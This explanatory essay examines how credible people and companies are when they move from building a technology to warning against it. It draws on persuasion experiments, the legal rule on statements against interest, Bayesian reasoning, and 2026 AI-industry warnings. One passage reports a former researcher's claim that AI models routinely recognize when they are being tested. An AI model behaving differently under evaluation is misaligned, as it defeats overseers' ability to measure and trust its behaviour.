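# How organizations that switch from building a technology to warning against it keep or lose credibility

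## What credibility is and how a change of side can alter it

People who build or sell a technology sometimes later warn the public about it. Some atomic bomb physicists, tobacco scientists and social media designers did so, as did the chemical company DuPont. AI researchers and AI companies now do it often. Psychologists, judges and probability theorists have worked on how much weight such a warning deserves, mostly while considering other cases.

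Two warnings from September 2026 show how much cases can differ. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. He wrote on X that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Within days Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for AI companies to slow, but not halt, the improvement of their models. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying of Coxon, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." The two men describe roughly the same danger, but Coxon gave up shares when he left, while Amodei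 runs a company that sells the technology and was preparing to sell its own stock to the public.

### Knowing the truth and telling it

Source credibility is how far an audience thinks a speaker knows the truth and will tell it. Psychologists call these two parts expertise and trustworthiness. *Processing political misinformation* defines expertise as the ability to give accurate information, and trustworthiness as the willingness to give information that the source believes is correct. Both are judgments the audience makes, and they depend on the subject. An audience may believe a reactor engineer about cracked welds but not about energy prices.

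Hanimann, Heimann and colleagues reviewed 259 quantitative studies published between 1951 and 2018 and found no consensus on what credibility is or how to measure it. Some papers, including *The continued influence effect and situation models*, also count a speaker's authority or attractiveness as part of credibility. Two studies that report a rise in "credibility" may therefore have measured different things.

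Knowledge bias is the audience's suspicion that a speaker's background has kept them from seeing the truth. Reporting bias is the suspicion that a speaker knows the truth but will not say it. If an engineer who has spent thirty years in the nuclear industry sincerely calls reactors safe, listeners may think the engineer honest but still give the opinion little weight. If a press officer who has read the accident file calls reactors safe, listeners may suspect the officer of lying to keep the job. Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020) argue in *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion* that some earlier researchers conflated bias with untrustworthiness, when people can see a speaker as biased without thinking them dishonest.

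The two terms come from experiments by the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes the mechanism they had in mind. Before hearing the message, listeners use what they know of the speaker to guess what the speaker will say. Afterwards they ask why the speaker said it. If a lobbyist for a factory says the factory is clean, the job already explains the statement, so listeners need not attribute it to the state of the river. This is called discounting. If the same lobbyist says the factory is poisoning the river, the job doesn't explain the statement, so listeners give more weight to the state of the river as the explanation. This is called augmentation. A change of side matters to an audience because it contradicts their guess. However, Wood expected the mechanism to fail when the message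 is very far from what listeners already think, since they may then refuse to accept the facts as a possible explanation.

### Trust, belief and truth

Whether an audience trusts a speaker, whether it believes the speaker's claim, and whether the claim is true are questions that can have different answers. Commentary on people who change sides tends to confuse them.

People can trust a speaker without believing the claim, as with the sincere engineer above, and they can also believe a claim from a source they distrust. Hovland and Weiss (1951) found in an experiment that people at first discounted material from sources they thought untrustworthy, but over time separated the content from its source and stopped discounting it. Even when trust and belief move together, the link can be weak. *The effect of source expertise*, a meta-analysis of health claims on social media, pooled 16 estimates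 from 10 papers and found that an expert source made a claim more persuasive by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with a margin of error that extended almost to zero. That finding covers only expertise in one setting, but it is a reason to be wary of assuming that a more credible speaker has persuaded the audience.

Whether a claim is true is a further question, which neither a survey of listeners nor an audience count can settle. According to paddo, Coxon's posts drew 169 million views, meaning they appeared on a screen that many times. That figure doesn't show how many readers trusted him, how many came to share his fears, or whether those fears are sound.

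### Four kinds of switch

"Changing sides" covers at least four different things, and they give an audience different things to go on.

- A person leaves and speaks out. The person stops building and bears the cost, which outsiders can often check: a salary, a career, unvested shares. The employer carries on as before.
- An organization changes its mission. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2000 to build advanced AI, now campaigns against building it. There were no sales to lose here. What such a group puts at stake is its past work and the people who supported it for that work.
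- A company stops selling a product and backs limits on it, as DuPont did with the refrigerant gases called CFCs. It loses revenue, but it may have a substitute ready, in which case the limits hurt its competitors more.
- A company warns but keeps building. Anthropic is the obvious current example.

The last of these may not be a switch at all. Anthropic has talked about AI risk since its founding, and in 2026 it changed only how much slowing it asked for. In November, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He argued that authoritarian states must not develop the technology first and that the benefits are large. He also thinks safe development is possible, and wrote that the company would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Because an audience cannot point to anything the company has abandoned,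 it has to judge the company's credibility by smaller acts, such as its commitment to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.

### Why a switch might raise belief

The simplest reason is that someone who worked on the product has seen things that outsiders have not. This helps only with claims that rest on what the person saw. Coxon told Mills that models now routinely recognize when researchers are testing them, and a person in his job is well placed to know. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but worried about what pressure would do later. That worry is a forecast, and his four months at the company and earlier time at OpenAI support it less directly.

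A speaker can also gain credibility by making a statement against interest, which is a claim that would lose them money, standing or allies if it were believed. American courts normally exclude hearsay, which is what somebody said outside the courtroom, but the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay* allows a statement so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

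The U.S. Supreme Court set a limit on this reasoning in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had caught Reginald Harris with 19 kilograms of cocaine in a rental car. He admitted to carrying the drugs and told an agent that they belonged to Williamson. The Court held that Harris's admissions about himself might deserve extra belief, but that they did not make his statements about Williamson more credible. Justice O'Connor wrote that mixing in some truth that damages the speaker is among the most effective ways to lie.

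The same distinction applies within a public warning. Saying "I helped build this and it is dangerous" may well require a sacrifice from the speaker, but adding "Therefore the government should restrain my competitors as well" may not. Amodei argues in his September essay that a coordinated slowdown would allow time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. If he is right, coordination is not a sacrifice for Anthropic, and his support for it cannot give people the extra reason to believe him that a sacrifice would, though coordination may still be a good idea.

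A second limit is that the legal rule addresses reporting bias much more than knowledge bias. It guards against lying by supporting an inference that the speaker *believes* the statement, but people often make sincere mistakes, even ones that seriously harm them.

A costly signal, a related but distinct idea, is an act that is informative because an insincere person would find it too expensive to copy. A statement against interest harms the speaker only if people believe it, whereas Coxon lost his unvested shares whether or not anyone believed him. The size of the loss alone doesn't show sincerity, because an insincere person might have accepted it too. A founder who has already sold their stake can denounce the old company at little cost, and someone with a better-paid post waiting at a think tank may come out ahead.

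The last argument is about surprise, and the evidence fits the theory well. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* reports a study in which participants moved further toward a claim when the testimony went against the source's known leaning. Older models cannot produce this pattern because they give each source a single probability of speaking falsely, whichever side the testimony supports. Politicians use the same inference. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders, who was about to introduce a bill to pause AI development, responded to Coxon's posts by stressing that the people building the technology admit the danger.

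### Why a switch might lower belief

A person who changes sides admits to having been wrong about something important, perhaps for years or for pay. Listeners may ask why that person's judgment should be better now. The convert can reply that they have since seen new evidence, which is a good reply if they can show it.

Inconsistency may also damage credibility by itself. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* reports an experiment in which unexpected claims lowered the perceived reliability of the people who made them. The argument from surprise, which this result seems to contradict, probably concerns a different kind of surprise. A claim gains credibility when it is unexpected from that particular speaker, but the speaker loses credibility when the claim is unexpected given what listeners believe about the world. "The chemical we sell is harmful"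 is mostly surprising in the first way. "The software we sell may kill everyone" is surprising in both ways, and it is hard to predict which effect will be stronger.

Finally, the speaker may have gained new motives along with the new opinion. The motivated-reversal critique is the charge that someone changed sides for money, attention, legal protection, market advantage or absolution, and that audiences should therefore discount the warning. Fortune reports that skeptics see AI companies' talk of catastrophe as a way to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon tried to preempt this charge by writing that his warning was not a "marketing stunt", and Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, which means trying to bend regulation to its own benefit.

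### How much a motive should count

Bayes' rule offers a way to weigh these considerations against each other. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) used it to study how the content of an argument combines with the reliability of its source, and found in experiments that the two multiply, as the rule predicts. For a warning, the rule in its odds form is:

posterior odds of danger = prior odds of danger × likelihood ratio

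The likelihood ratio is the probability of the warning if the danger is real, divided by its probability if the danger is not real. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a product is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25).

| Who warns | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Listener's new probability |
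|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong campaigner | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Seller of the product | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 71% |
| Seller with money from a rival | 0.3 | 0.15 | 2 | 33% |

The campaigner would probably have warned whether or not the danger was real, so the warning raises the odds that it is real only from 0.25 to 0.375. The seller usually keeps quiet even when the danger is real, but hardly ever raises a false alarm, so a warning from the seller raises the odds tenfold, to 2.5. If a rival firm pays the seller, and the payment makes a false alarm five times as likely but changes nothing else, the warning raises the odds only to 0.5.

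In this example the motive matters only through the false-warning rate, the chance that the speaker would warn if there were no danger. A critic who points out that a convert has a book to sell therefore still has to argue that the book makes a false warning appreciably more likely. Money can also raise the chance of a true warning. If the rival's payment had doubled that chance to 0.6, the ratio would be 4 and the listener would end at 50%. A paid liar's warning deserves the same weight as an honest enthusiast's if the two raise false alarms equally often and true ones equally often.

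Silence is also evidence, but here the campaigner's counts for more than the seller's. If the campaigner says nothing, the listener's 20% estimate should drop to about 6%. If the seller says nothing, it should drop only to about 15%, because sellers usually say nothing anyway.

The seller in the table is one particular speaker, chosen before anyone knew who would warn, but a large company has many employees, and the public hears from the ones who quit. This complicates every case in which a single employee leaves. Suppose each of 1,000 employees independently has a 0.3% chance of raising a false alarm. The chance that at least one does so is then about 95% when there is no danger. Even if each employee is ten times as likely to speak up when the danger is real, the news that at least one has resigned and warned should barely change a listener's estimate of the danger. The number of warners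 would be much more informative, because a listener should expect about three if the technology is harmless and about thirty if it is dangerous.

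## Experiments on people who contradict their interest or their past position

Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested whether audiences give extra weight to speakers who argue against their own interest. Fewer experiments cover speakers who contradict something they used to believe. People who quit a company to warn about its product usually do both. The experiments mostly separate the two, so it is possible to ask how each affects trust in the speaker and belief in the claim.

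### Speakers who argue against their interest

In an experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), a criminal argued either for or against stronger courts. Criminals have a reason to want weak courts, so an argument for stronger ones is unexpected. Wood lists this among nine studies in which audiences generally found a speaker who took the unexpected side more honest and impartial, and changed their own opinions more. She adds that the effect did not always appear. Few of the experimenters had measured what their audiences expected, so some may not have surprised them.

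The criminal's two speeches also made opposite claims, so listeners who already wanted stronger courts would have had a second reason to like one of them. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) avoided this problem by having their speaker always take the same side. As Wood describes the design, students read about a small town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river for good. The speaker, a lawyer running for mayor, argued for the environment. The experimenters varied whether he had associated with industry or with environmentalists in the past, and whether he was speaking to company workers or to a mix of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

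Students who read that the lawyer had an environmentalist past thought his past explained his position. They judged him sincere but doubted that he saw the issue accurately (knowledge bias), and he persuaded them less than the lawyer from industry did. Students who read that he was speaking to environmentalists thought he was telling the crowd what it wanted to hear (reporting bias), and he was less persuasive than when he was described as speaking to the workers.

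The lawyer from industry resembles an insider who turns on a former employer. But the students learned only about his old affiliation. They read no old speech defending the company, so they saw him go against his background but not contradict himself.

In Wood's own follow-up, 288 women studying psychology read two interviews with a student called Jim H. In the first he was strongly for or against unlimited free speech. In the second he argued for or against restricting pornography on campus, always taking the side that the reader opposed. His second position was surprising when it conflicted with his first, as when he defended free speech and then asked for restrictions. Readers rated him as less biased and more objective when his position was surprising than when it was predictable, and thought that factual evidence had influenced his view more. They found him equally sincere in every version.

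The evidence that Jim changed anyone's mind is poor. The effect on opinions was only marginally significant, and neither the surprising Jim nor the predictable one differed reliably from a control version whose background readers did not know. The thesis also contradicts itself about the direction of the effect. In the results section, readers moved further toward the predictable Jim, but in the discussion they moved further toward the surprising one, as the theory requires. I would not rely much on either statement.

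Moderate and extreme versions of Jim's position had about the same effect, contrary to Wood's expectation about extreme messages. But even an extreme opinion about campus pornography is familiar. A warning that a product could kill everyone is much further from what most people believe, so her result may not apply to it.

### When surprise makes people check the arguments

Wood's readers also remembered fewer of Jim's arguments when he surprised them. Wood's explanation is that they saw little need to study his arguments once they had decided he was unbiased. *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation* (Petty, Fleming and colleagues, 2001) describes a more direct test by Priester and Petty (1995), who gave some readers strong arguments and others weak ones. Careful readers should find the strong arguments much more persuasive, so the gap in persuasion between the two groups shows how closely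 people are reading. When the speaker argued against self-interest, trust went up and the gap shrank. This happened mainly among people low in "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys thinking.

A visible sacrifice can therefore make an audience more likely to accept a poorly argued warning instead of judging it on its merits.

Petty and colleagues suspected that this holds only when the speaker personally loses something. In their first experiment, 66 White students at Ohio State University read the opening of a letter from Bill Johnston, a Black student at another university, about who should receive free tuition. In one pair of letters, Johnston was a finalist for a single scholarship and recommended either himself or a rival. In the other pair, he recommended either minority students or the children of alumni, a group he did not belong to. Readers rated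 his trustworthiness from −3 to +3.

Readers trusted Johnston more when he recommended his rival (1.86) than when he recommended himself (0.83). Recommending the children of alumni over minority students, his own group, did not raise their trust. His rating was 0.87, against 1.36 when he backed minority students, and chance could explain that difference. Both kinds of unexpected letter surprised readers. Of those who saw him recommend his rival, 39% called him selfless or something similar without prompting, while nobody used such words about the letters on groups. Petty and colleagues suggest that going against one's own group can look principled or disloyal, and that the two impressions may cancel out. A further test with 48 people added a White writer whose parents were alumni, and it too found that unexpected letters caused more surprise but no more trust.

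The second experiment tested the effect of surprise when it brings no extra trust. In it, 288 White students read a full article proposing free tuition for one of the two groups in return for work at the university. The strong version argued, for example, that the savings would pay for research and teaching, while the weak version said the university would spend them on paint, mowing equipment and shrubs. The students then rated the proposal on scales from 1 to 9.

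| Readers | Writer favors | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | His own group | 5.04 | 4.83 |
| All | The other group | 5.94 | 4.65 |
| Low need for cognition | His own group | 5.00 | 5.35 |
| Low need for cognition | The other group | 6.07 | 4.45 |
| High need for cognition | His own group | 5.08 | 4.32 |
| High need for cognition | The other group | 5.80 | 4.84 |

When the writer favored his own group, readers as a whole barely distinguished strong arguments from weak ones. When he favored the other group, the gap grew to about 1.3 points, mostly because strong arguments did better. Weak arguments lost only about 0.2 points, and that loss was concentrated among people who don't especially enjoy thinking. They apparently read an expected message casually and paid more attention when the message surprised them. People who do enjoy thinking distinguished strong arguments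 from weak ones whichever group he favored.

This suggests that people will treat two kinds of dissenter in technology differently. A researcher who gives up a fortune to issue a warning should gain trust and face less scrutiny. A researcher who criticizes the field from a secure university job goes against colleagues but loses little, and should face more scrutiny without gaining trust. Many people who leave companies both give up money and go against colleagues. Petty and colleagues think that in such cases the gain in trust outweighs the other effect and scrutiny falls, but they never compared the two kinds of conflict in one test of scrutiny. Their participants also read about tuition at another university, where they had no stake. People who thought their own lives depended on the answer might read a warning closely whoever gave it.

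### Speakers who have changed their minds

Unlike the speakers discussed so far, converts have to take back an earlier position, and in early experiments audiences responded well to them. Dutton (1973) studied "maverick" speakers who had abandoned a comfortable position for a new one. According to *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change* (Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, 2019), audiences trusted the mavericks more than speakers who delivered their organization's official line, and moved further toward the mavericks' opinions.

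The comparison with employees who repeat their employer's line probably makes the mavericks look better. Such employees are a very clear case of suspected reporting bias, and many kinds of speaker would look trustworthy beside them. For a company insider who turns critic, the more interesting comparison is with an outsider who was a critic all along.

Levine and Valle (1975) had an audience hear about alcohol from either a reformed alcoholic or a lifelong teetotaller. The audience rated the reformed alcoholic more favorably as a communicator. Like an engineer who turns against a technology he built, the reformed alcoholic had come to warn against something he once did. But unlike the teetotaller, he knew first-hand what drinking does, so the audience may have favored him for his experience rather than his change of mind. His past is also easier to forgive than the engineer's, because he harmed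 himself, at least in part, whereas someone who built a dangerous product was paid to expose other people to it. And a favorable rating of the speaker doesn't show that anyone came to think differently about alcohol.

Reich and Tormala (2013) asked when contradicting oneself is persuasive, and proposed a "contradiction effect". Reich (2014), in *The upside of evaluative inconsistency*, describes experiments on medical decisions, university policies and real consumer choices. Speakers who changed their stated opinion could be more persuasive than speakers who gave their opinion once or repeated the same opinion, seemingly because people try to explain the change, and give the new opinion more weight if they conclude that the speaker has thought harder and looked at more information.

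The advantage appeared only when the speaker gave strong arguments, both opinions came from the same person, and the audience already trusted the speaker. Otherwise it disappeared or reversed.

The condition about trust is a problem for people who leave a distrusted industry. It implies that a change of mind makes already trusted speakers more persuasive but does not reliably help distrusted ones. An executive whom the public regards as a liar may be less persuasive after recanting than if they had never held the original position. The condition about arguments also matters, because many people who resign publicly state a conclusion and insist they are sincere but give few reasons.

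### Mark Lynas on genetically modified crops

The most detailed of these experiments uses a real convert, Mark Lynas, a British environmental writer who helped lead the movement against genetically modified (GM) crops. In 2013 he told the Oxford Farming Conference that he had been wrong. His speech was a conversion message, in which speakers say what they used to believe, what they believe now and, often, why they changed.

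Lyons and colleagues recruited 727 American adults online in the spring of 2017, of whom 597 are in the main analysis. Each person watched one of three videos cut from the speech:

- **Advocacy, 90 seconds.** Lynas says that GM crops need less insecticide and bring billions of dollars to farmers in developing countries. He adds that farmers in India and Brazil wanted the crops enough to get hold of pirated versions, and that genetic modification alters plants more safely and exactly than ordinary breeding does.
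- **Short conversion, 83 seconds.** He lists the opposite beliefs that he used to hold, calls them myths and makes the same four points.
- **Explained conversion, 3 minutes 15 seconds.** He also describes how he changed. He came to see the anti-GM movement as anti-science, which clashed with his reliance on science in his climate work, and so he went and read the research.

Participants answered five questions about GM food, such as whether they would eat it and whether they would support a ban. They also rated Lynas's credibility and, separately, how convincing they found his reasons (perceived argument strength). The table shows how each conversion video compared with the advocacy video.

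| Outcome | Short conversion | Explained conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of Lynas, 7-point scale | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| Perceived argument strength, 7-point scale | +0.28 | +0.28 |
| Attitude to GM food, by way of argument strength | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Attitude to GM food, direct effect | −0.06 | −0.02 |

The differences in argument strength were large enough to distinguish from zero, but the differences in credibility were not. The conversion videos raised perceived argument strength by 0.28 points, and each extra point went with an attitude about 0.53 standardized units more favorable. Multiplying these gives the figure of 0.15, a modest effect given that people's attitudes typically varied by about 0.75 units. Lyons and colleagues conclude that conversion messages work through the arguments and not through the speaker's credibility. Explaining the conversion made no difference to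 how strong the arguments seemed.

They theorize that when a speaker doesn't fit the audience's expectations, people pay less attention to who is speaking and more to what the speaker says. This agrees with what Petty and colleagues found for writers who went against their own group, as Lynas did. Going against his group might have made environmentalists respond differently from everyone else, but the experiment showed no sign that the effect through argument strength depended on how environmentalist a viewer was.

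#### How far the results go

The study's announcement goes beyond its reported results. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Can a Critic Who Becomes a Believer Sway Others?*, Lyons says that people who saw the conversion message "had a more favorable attitude toward GM foods" than people who saw the simple one. The paper's introduction makes a similar statement, but its results section reports the part of the difference attributed to argument strength, without a test of the overall difference. Adding the positive and negative parts gives an overall difference of about 0.08 units for the short conversion and 0.13 for the explained one. Judging by the margins of error on the other estimates, neither is clearly different from zero.

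The evidence that perceived argument strength changed attitudes is also weaker than it appears. One question on argument strength asked whether each argument "helped me feel confident about GM crops", while the attitude questions asked how confident people were that GM food is safe. Anyone who liked GM food for any reason would tend to score high on both. Participants also answered the attitude questions first, so some may have rated the arguments to match the attitude they had just expressed. These problems don't affect the finding that people rated the converts' arguments as stronger, because participants were randomly assigned to videos.

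It is less clear that the conversion itself made the arguments seem stronger. Both conversion videos raised and answered common objections to GM crops, which the advocacy video did not. Earlier research had found that messages which raise and rebut objections persuade better than one-sided ones. A lifelong supporter of GM crops could have done the same by saying "Many people believe that these crops need more chemicals, and they are mistaken." Without such a video, nobody can tell how much of the 0.28 points came from Lynas's history and how much from the rebuttals.

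The comparison group also has a problem, because 54% of those who saw the advocacy video said the speaker had changed his mind, compared with 92% and 91% of those who saw the conversion videos. Many of the 54% may have been guessing, since it was a yes-or-no question. But if some of them believed he had converted, the experiment would have understated any credit he got for converting.

Finally, failing to find a gain in credibility does not show that there was none. The estimate of 0.13 points for the explained conversion has a margin of error of about 0.22 in either direction, so the data are consistent with a gain as large as the one in argument strength. One of the paper's printed intervals for the path through credibility even excludes zero, although the estimated effect on attitudes is only about a hundredth of a unit. The second half of the paper's subtitle, *Strong Arguments, Not Costly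 Signals*, is therefore too confident.

#### The direction of the change

Lynas went from opposing a technology to favoring it, and toward the scientific consensus. The builders who now warn about their products went the other way, in some cases well ahead of any consensus. Lyons and colleagues note that a change from favoring something to opposing it might work differently, and that few of their participants knew or cared much about GM food. Only 8% said they knew a lot about it, and 19% called it very or extremely important.

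A builder who turns to warning could be more or less persuasive than Lynas, who told people that crops they feared were safe but had never made those crops. The builder's inside knowledge should help. But the builder must also admit to having helped create the danger, often for good pay, which gives the audience reason for resentment as well as trust. A direct test for AI would give different groups the same warning, attributed to a current developer, a former developer or a lifelong critic, and measure belief in the danger separately from trust in the speaker.

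The reaction to Lynas outside the laboratory shows something a survey about videos can miss, which is that people who agree with a convert's new position may still question his motives for adopting it. Discover's *The Knotty Biotech Issue* quotes the paleoanthropologist John Hawks, who agreed with Lynas's new stance and was glad he had started reading the science, but called the stance "transparently opportunistic" because books had proved more profitable for him than activism. The article's author replied that Lynas already had two books out before he changed his mind about GM crops. Lynas therefore didn't need the conversion to become an author, but it may still have helped his career.

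### Trusting the speaker and being moved by the argument

If Lyons and colleagues are right, a conversion message can improve an audience's opinion of the arguments without changing its opinion of the speaker. Other research makes this plausible. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) gave students either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable speaker. Students who expected to discuss the topic later were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, but the speaker's likability had no effect on them. Likability isn't the same as trustworthiness, but the experiment suggests that people with a reason to care about a topic rely more on content.

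Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978), in *The persuasive effects of source credibility*, found that a highly credible speaker could be more persuasive than a less credible one, equally persuasive or less persuasive, and that the audience's initial opinion seemed to matter. A warning from a trusted insider may therefore affect people who were already worried differently from people who were not.

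The effect of credibility can also wear off. Macmillan's *The Sleeper Effect* reports that in Hovland and Weiss's experiment, credible authors had lost their advantage after four weeks. Lyons and colleagues share the common view among psychologists that opinions based on arguments last longer, but they measured attitudes only once, just after the video. If they are right, a dramatic resignation might persuade people for a few weeks, and any lasting effect would depend on the reasons given for it.

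Audiences may even hold insiders to a higher standard. *Sequential information processing in persuasion* proposes that people expect convincing evidence from an expert, so weak arguments from one can produce a contrast effect, in which people react against the message because it falls short of their expectations. If so, an engineer who warns about a reactor in vague terms could be less persuasive than an equally vague layperson.

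### When a change of mind looks hypocritical

Politicians who change their minds often meet a harsher reaction than Lynas got from the participants. Kreps, Laurin and Merritt (2017) found that people judge leaders as hypocritical when they drop a position they had presented as moral. According to a summary on Kellogg Insight's *Richard E. Petty* page, research by Teeny, Lanzalotta and Petty found that unexpectedness was an important part of what made a choice seem hypocritical. Surprise can apparently make some people look hypocritical, even though it made the lawyer from industry look unbiased.

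These findings do not necessarily conflict with those on Lynas. His opposition to GM crops was surely a moral cause to many of his allies, but the credibility scale measured sincerity, accuracy and expertise, among other things, and not hypocrisy. A person can be sincere today and still look hypocritical given what they said before. In the video that explained his change of mind, Lynas also presented it as loyalty to a principle, saying in effect that he had always believed in following the science but had failed to do so on this subject.

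Whether a safety warning counts as a moral reversal depends mostly on how the speaker justified the earlier work. An engineer who said a reactor's welds were sound and now reports cracks has corrected a factual claim. People may question the engineer's competence, but they have no broken moral commitment to resent. A founder who called building a technology a duty to humanity and now calls it wrong has reversed a moral position, so the finding on leaders applies directly.

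Many cases fall between these two. Someone who always said that a technology should go ahead only if it was safe, and who now thinks it is unsafe, has kept the principle but changed a belief about the facts. An audience might still hear a moral reversal, especially if the person spent years giving speeches about cures and prosperity that mentioned the safety condition only in passing.

Critics can call a company hypocritical for warning about a product it still sells, even if the company has never changed its mind. An experiment on leaders who abandon old positions cannot show how people weigh that kind of inconsistency.

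The finding on leaders gives builders a reason to be careful with moral language early on. Calling a product a moral necessity may win public support while the product looks safe, but builders then lose more credibility if they later admit it isn't.

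## Experiments on companies that claim to act in the public interest

The experiments so far tested individual speakers, and there are reasons to doubt that the findings carry over to companies. People expect a company to pursue profit, so they can easily attribute its talk of the public good to that motive. Different people speak for a company, so the chief executive may warn about a product while the sales staff promote it and lobbyists fight a law against it. A company can also reverse its position more easily than an engineer who resigned in protest, because a new board can drop a safety pledge. Even listeners who think the chief executive is sincere can't be sure how long the company will keep its position.

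Psychologists and marketing researchers have run experiments on companies, mostly about the reasons companies give for a policy and about their charitable giving. These experiments apply only by analogy to a company that warns about its own main product.

### Defying a stereotype

Peters, Covello and McCallum (1997), in *The determinants of trust and credibility in environmental risk communication*, used survey data to show that trust in an organization depended on how knowledgeable, how open and honest, and how caring people thought it was. For industry, the quality most strongly associated with trust was concern and care. For government it was commitment, and for citizen groups it was knowledge and expertise. These are roughly the qualities that people tend to doubt in each type of organization, and Peters and colleagues concluded that defying a negative stereotype is key to gaining trust.

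A survey of perceptions cannot show whether people trust a company because it seems to care or think it cares because they already trust it. Someone who trusts the local chemical plant because a relative works there will probably also call it caring. The survey result also doesn't show how a company that starts warning people can convince them that it cares. The easiest way is to say so, but experiments suggest that this can backfire.

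### Giving a reason that nobody expects

Carbon capture and storage means collecting carbon dioxide at power plants or factories and pumping it underground, for instance into empty gas fields. Oil and gas companies and environmental groups both took part in the Dutch national research programme on it, so *Origins and consequences of public trust* (Terwel, 2009) could compare how people react when organizations with very different reputations support the same technology.

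He began with an online survey of 264 Dutch adults, each of whom rated one of three real environmental groups or one of three real companies. On a scale from 1 to 7, they trusted the groups more (5.02) than the companies (4.27), although they thought both equally competent. They thought the companies mainly wanted money and a better image, while the groups mainly wanted to benefit the public. This difference in perceived motives accounted statistically for the gap in trust.

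In the experiment that followed, 78 students read part of a report in favor of carbon storage. The report came from either environmental groups or industrial companies, and gave either an environmental reason (the new power plants would cause less acidification) or an economic one (storage would help Dutch exports and services). Trust averaged 4.12 when the reason matched the motive people expected and 3.55 when it did not, a difference just short of statistical significance.

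The result for companies alone was weaker. *Just say what they expect you to say* (Terwel, Harinck and colleagues, 2009), an earlier report of the same experiment, reports that companies looked less honest when they gave the environmental reason (3.03) than when they gave the economic one (3.58), but chance could explain that difference. Environmental groups clearly looked less honest when they gave the economic reason (3.75) than when they gave the environmental one (4.64).

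A further experiment with 51 students dealt only with companies, and there the effect was large.

| Reasons the companies gave | Trust | Perceived honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Two environmental reasons | 2.84 | 2.92 |
| Two economic reasons | 3.84 | 4.29 |
| One of each | 4.10 | 4.00 |

Companies that gave only environmental reasons lost about a point of trust. Those that gave one environmental and one economic reason were trusted about as much as those that gave only economic reasons. About 17 students read each version, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but their direction agrees with the earlier experiment.

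### Good works by companies with bad reputations

*The Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility Activities on Companies With Bad Reputations* (Yoon, Gürhan-Canli and Schwarz, 2006) tested whether acting in the public interest improves people's opinion of a disliked company. In the first experiment, 128 students read about an invented Belgian cigarette maker. Some learned that it gave money to cancer charities, which deal with harm its product causes, and others that it gave to environmental charities. They learned this from either the company's advertising or an independent organization that rates companies. A control group heard nothing about donations.

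The second experiment, with 124 students, replaced the cigarette maker with the oil company Exxon, which was described unflatteringly, and the ratings organization with a newspaper. This time, the environmental charities were the ones whose cause was related to the company's harm. The students rated the companies from 1 (very unfavorable) to 7.

| What students read about gifts | Cigarette maker | Exxon |
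|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.27 | 3.24 |
| Cause close to the harm, company advertising | 2.31 | 2.03 |
| Cause close to the harm, independent source | 3.45 | 3.12 |
| Unrelated cause, company advertising | 3.46 | 3.61 |
| Unrelated cause, independent source | 4.38 | 5.13 |

Gifts made students like the company more only when the cause was unrelated to the harm and someone other than the company reported them. When the company advertised gifts to a cause close to the harm, students liked it less than if they had heard of no gifts. The other two combinations made no reliable difference.

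The students did not think the company had lied about the gifts, and they found the information about equally believable in every version. They also assumed in every version that the company wanted to improve its image, rating this at more than 6.5 out of 7. But their belief that it *also* cared about the cause varied between versions. An obvious selfish motive alone therefore did not condemn the company, which is a problem for critics who treat such a motive as conclusive.

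Yoon and colleagues suggest that when a company gives to a cause close to the harm its business causes, it invites people to ask why it doesn't change the business if it cares. A company that warns about its own product invites the same question, since the warning is always about harm it causes. It also usually delivers the warning itself. In both ways it resembles the company in the worst row of the table, although a warning may hurt sales in a way that a donation does not.

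### Why acting against type helps some speakers and hurts others

Terwel and colleagues noted that their result contradicts expectancy violation theory, which predicts that people judge someone who breaks a stereotype more extremely, and more favorably if the surprise is pleasant. Under this theory, an oil company should gain trust when it talks about the environment. The researchers suggested that giving an argument may not be the kind of surprise the theory covers.

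Whether the speakers went against their own interests probably explains much of the difference. The lawyer from industry in the pollution experiment took a position that his background gave him reason to avoid. The companies in the carbon storage experiments supported storage whichever reason they gave. Giving an environmental reason did not go against their interests, so readers had no reason to revise their guess about the motive.

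That explains why the noble reason did not help, but not why it hurt. Readers already believed that the companies wanted money, so a company that mentioned only the environment seemed to be leaving out a motive that both it and its readers knew about. Readers could then suspect it of hiding other things too. This suspicion is called reporting bias, and the honesty ratings are consistent with it.

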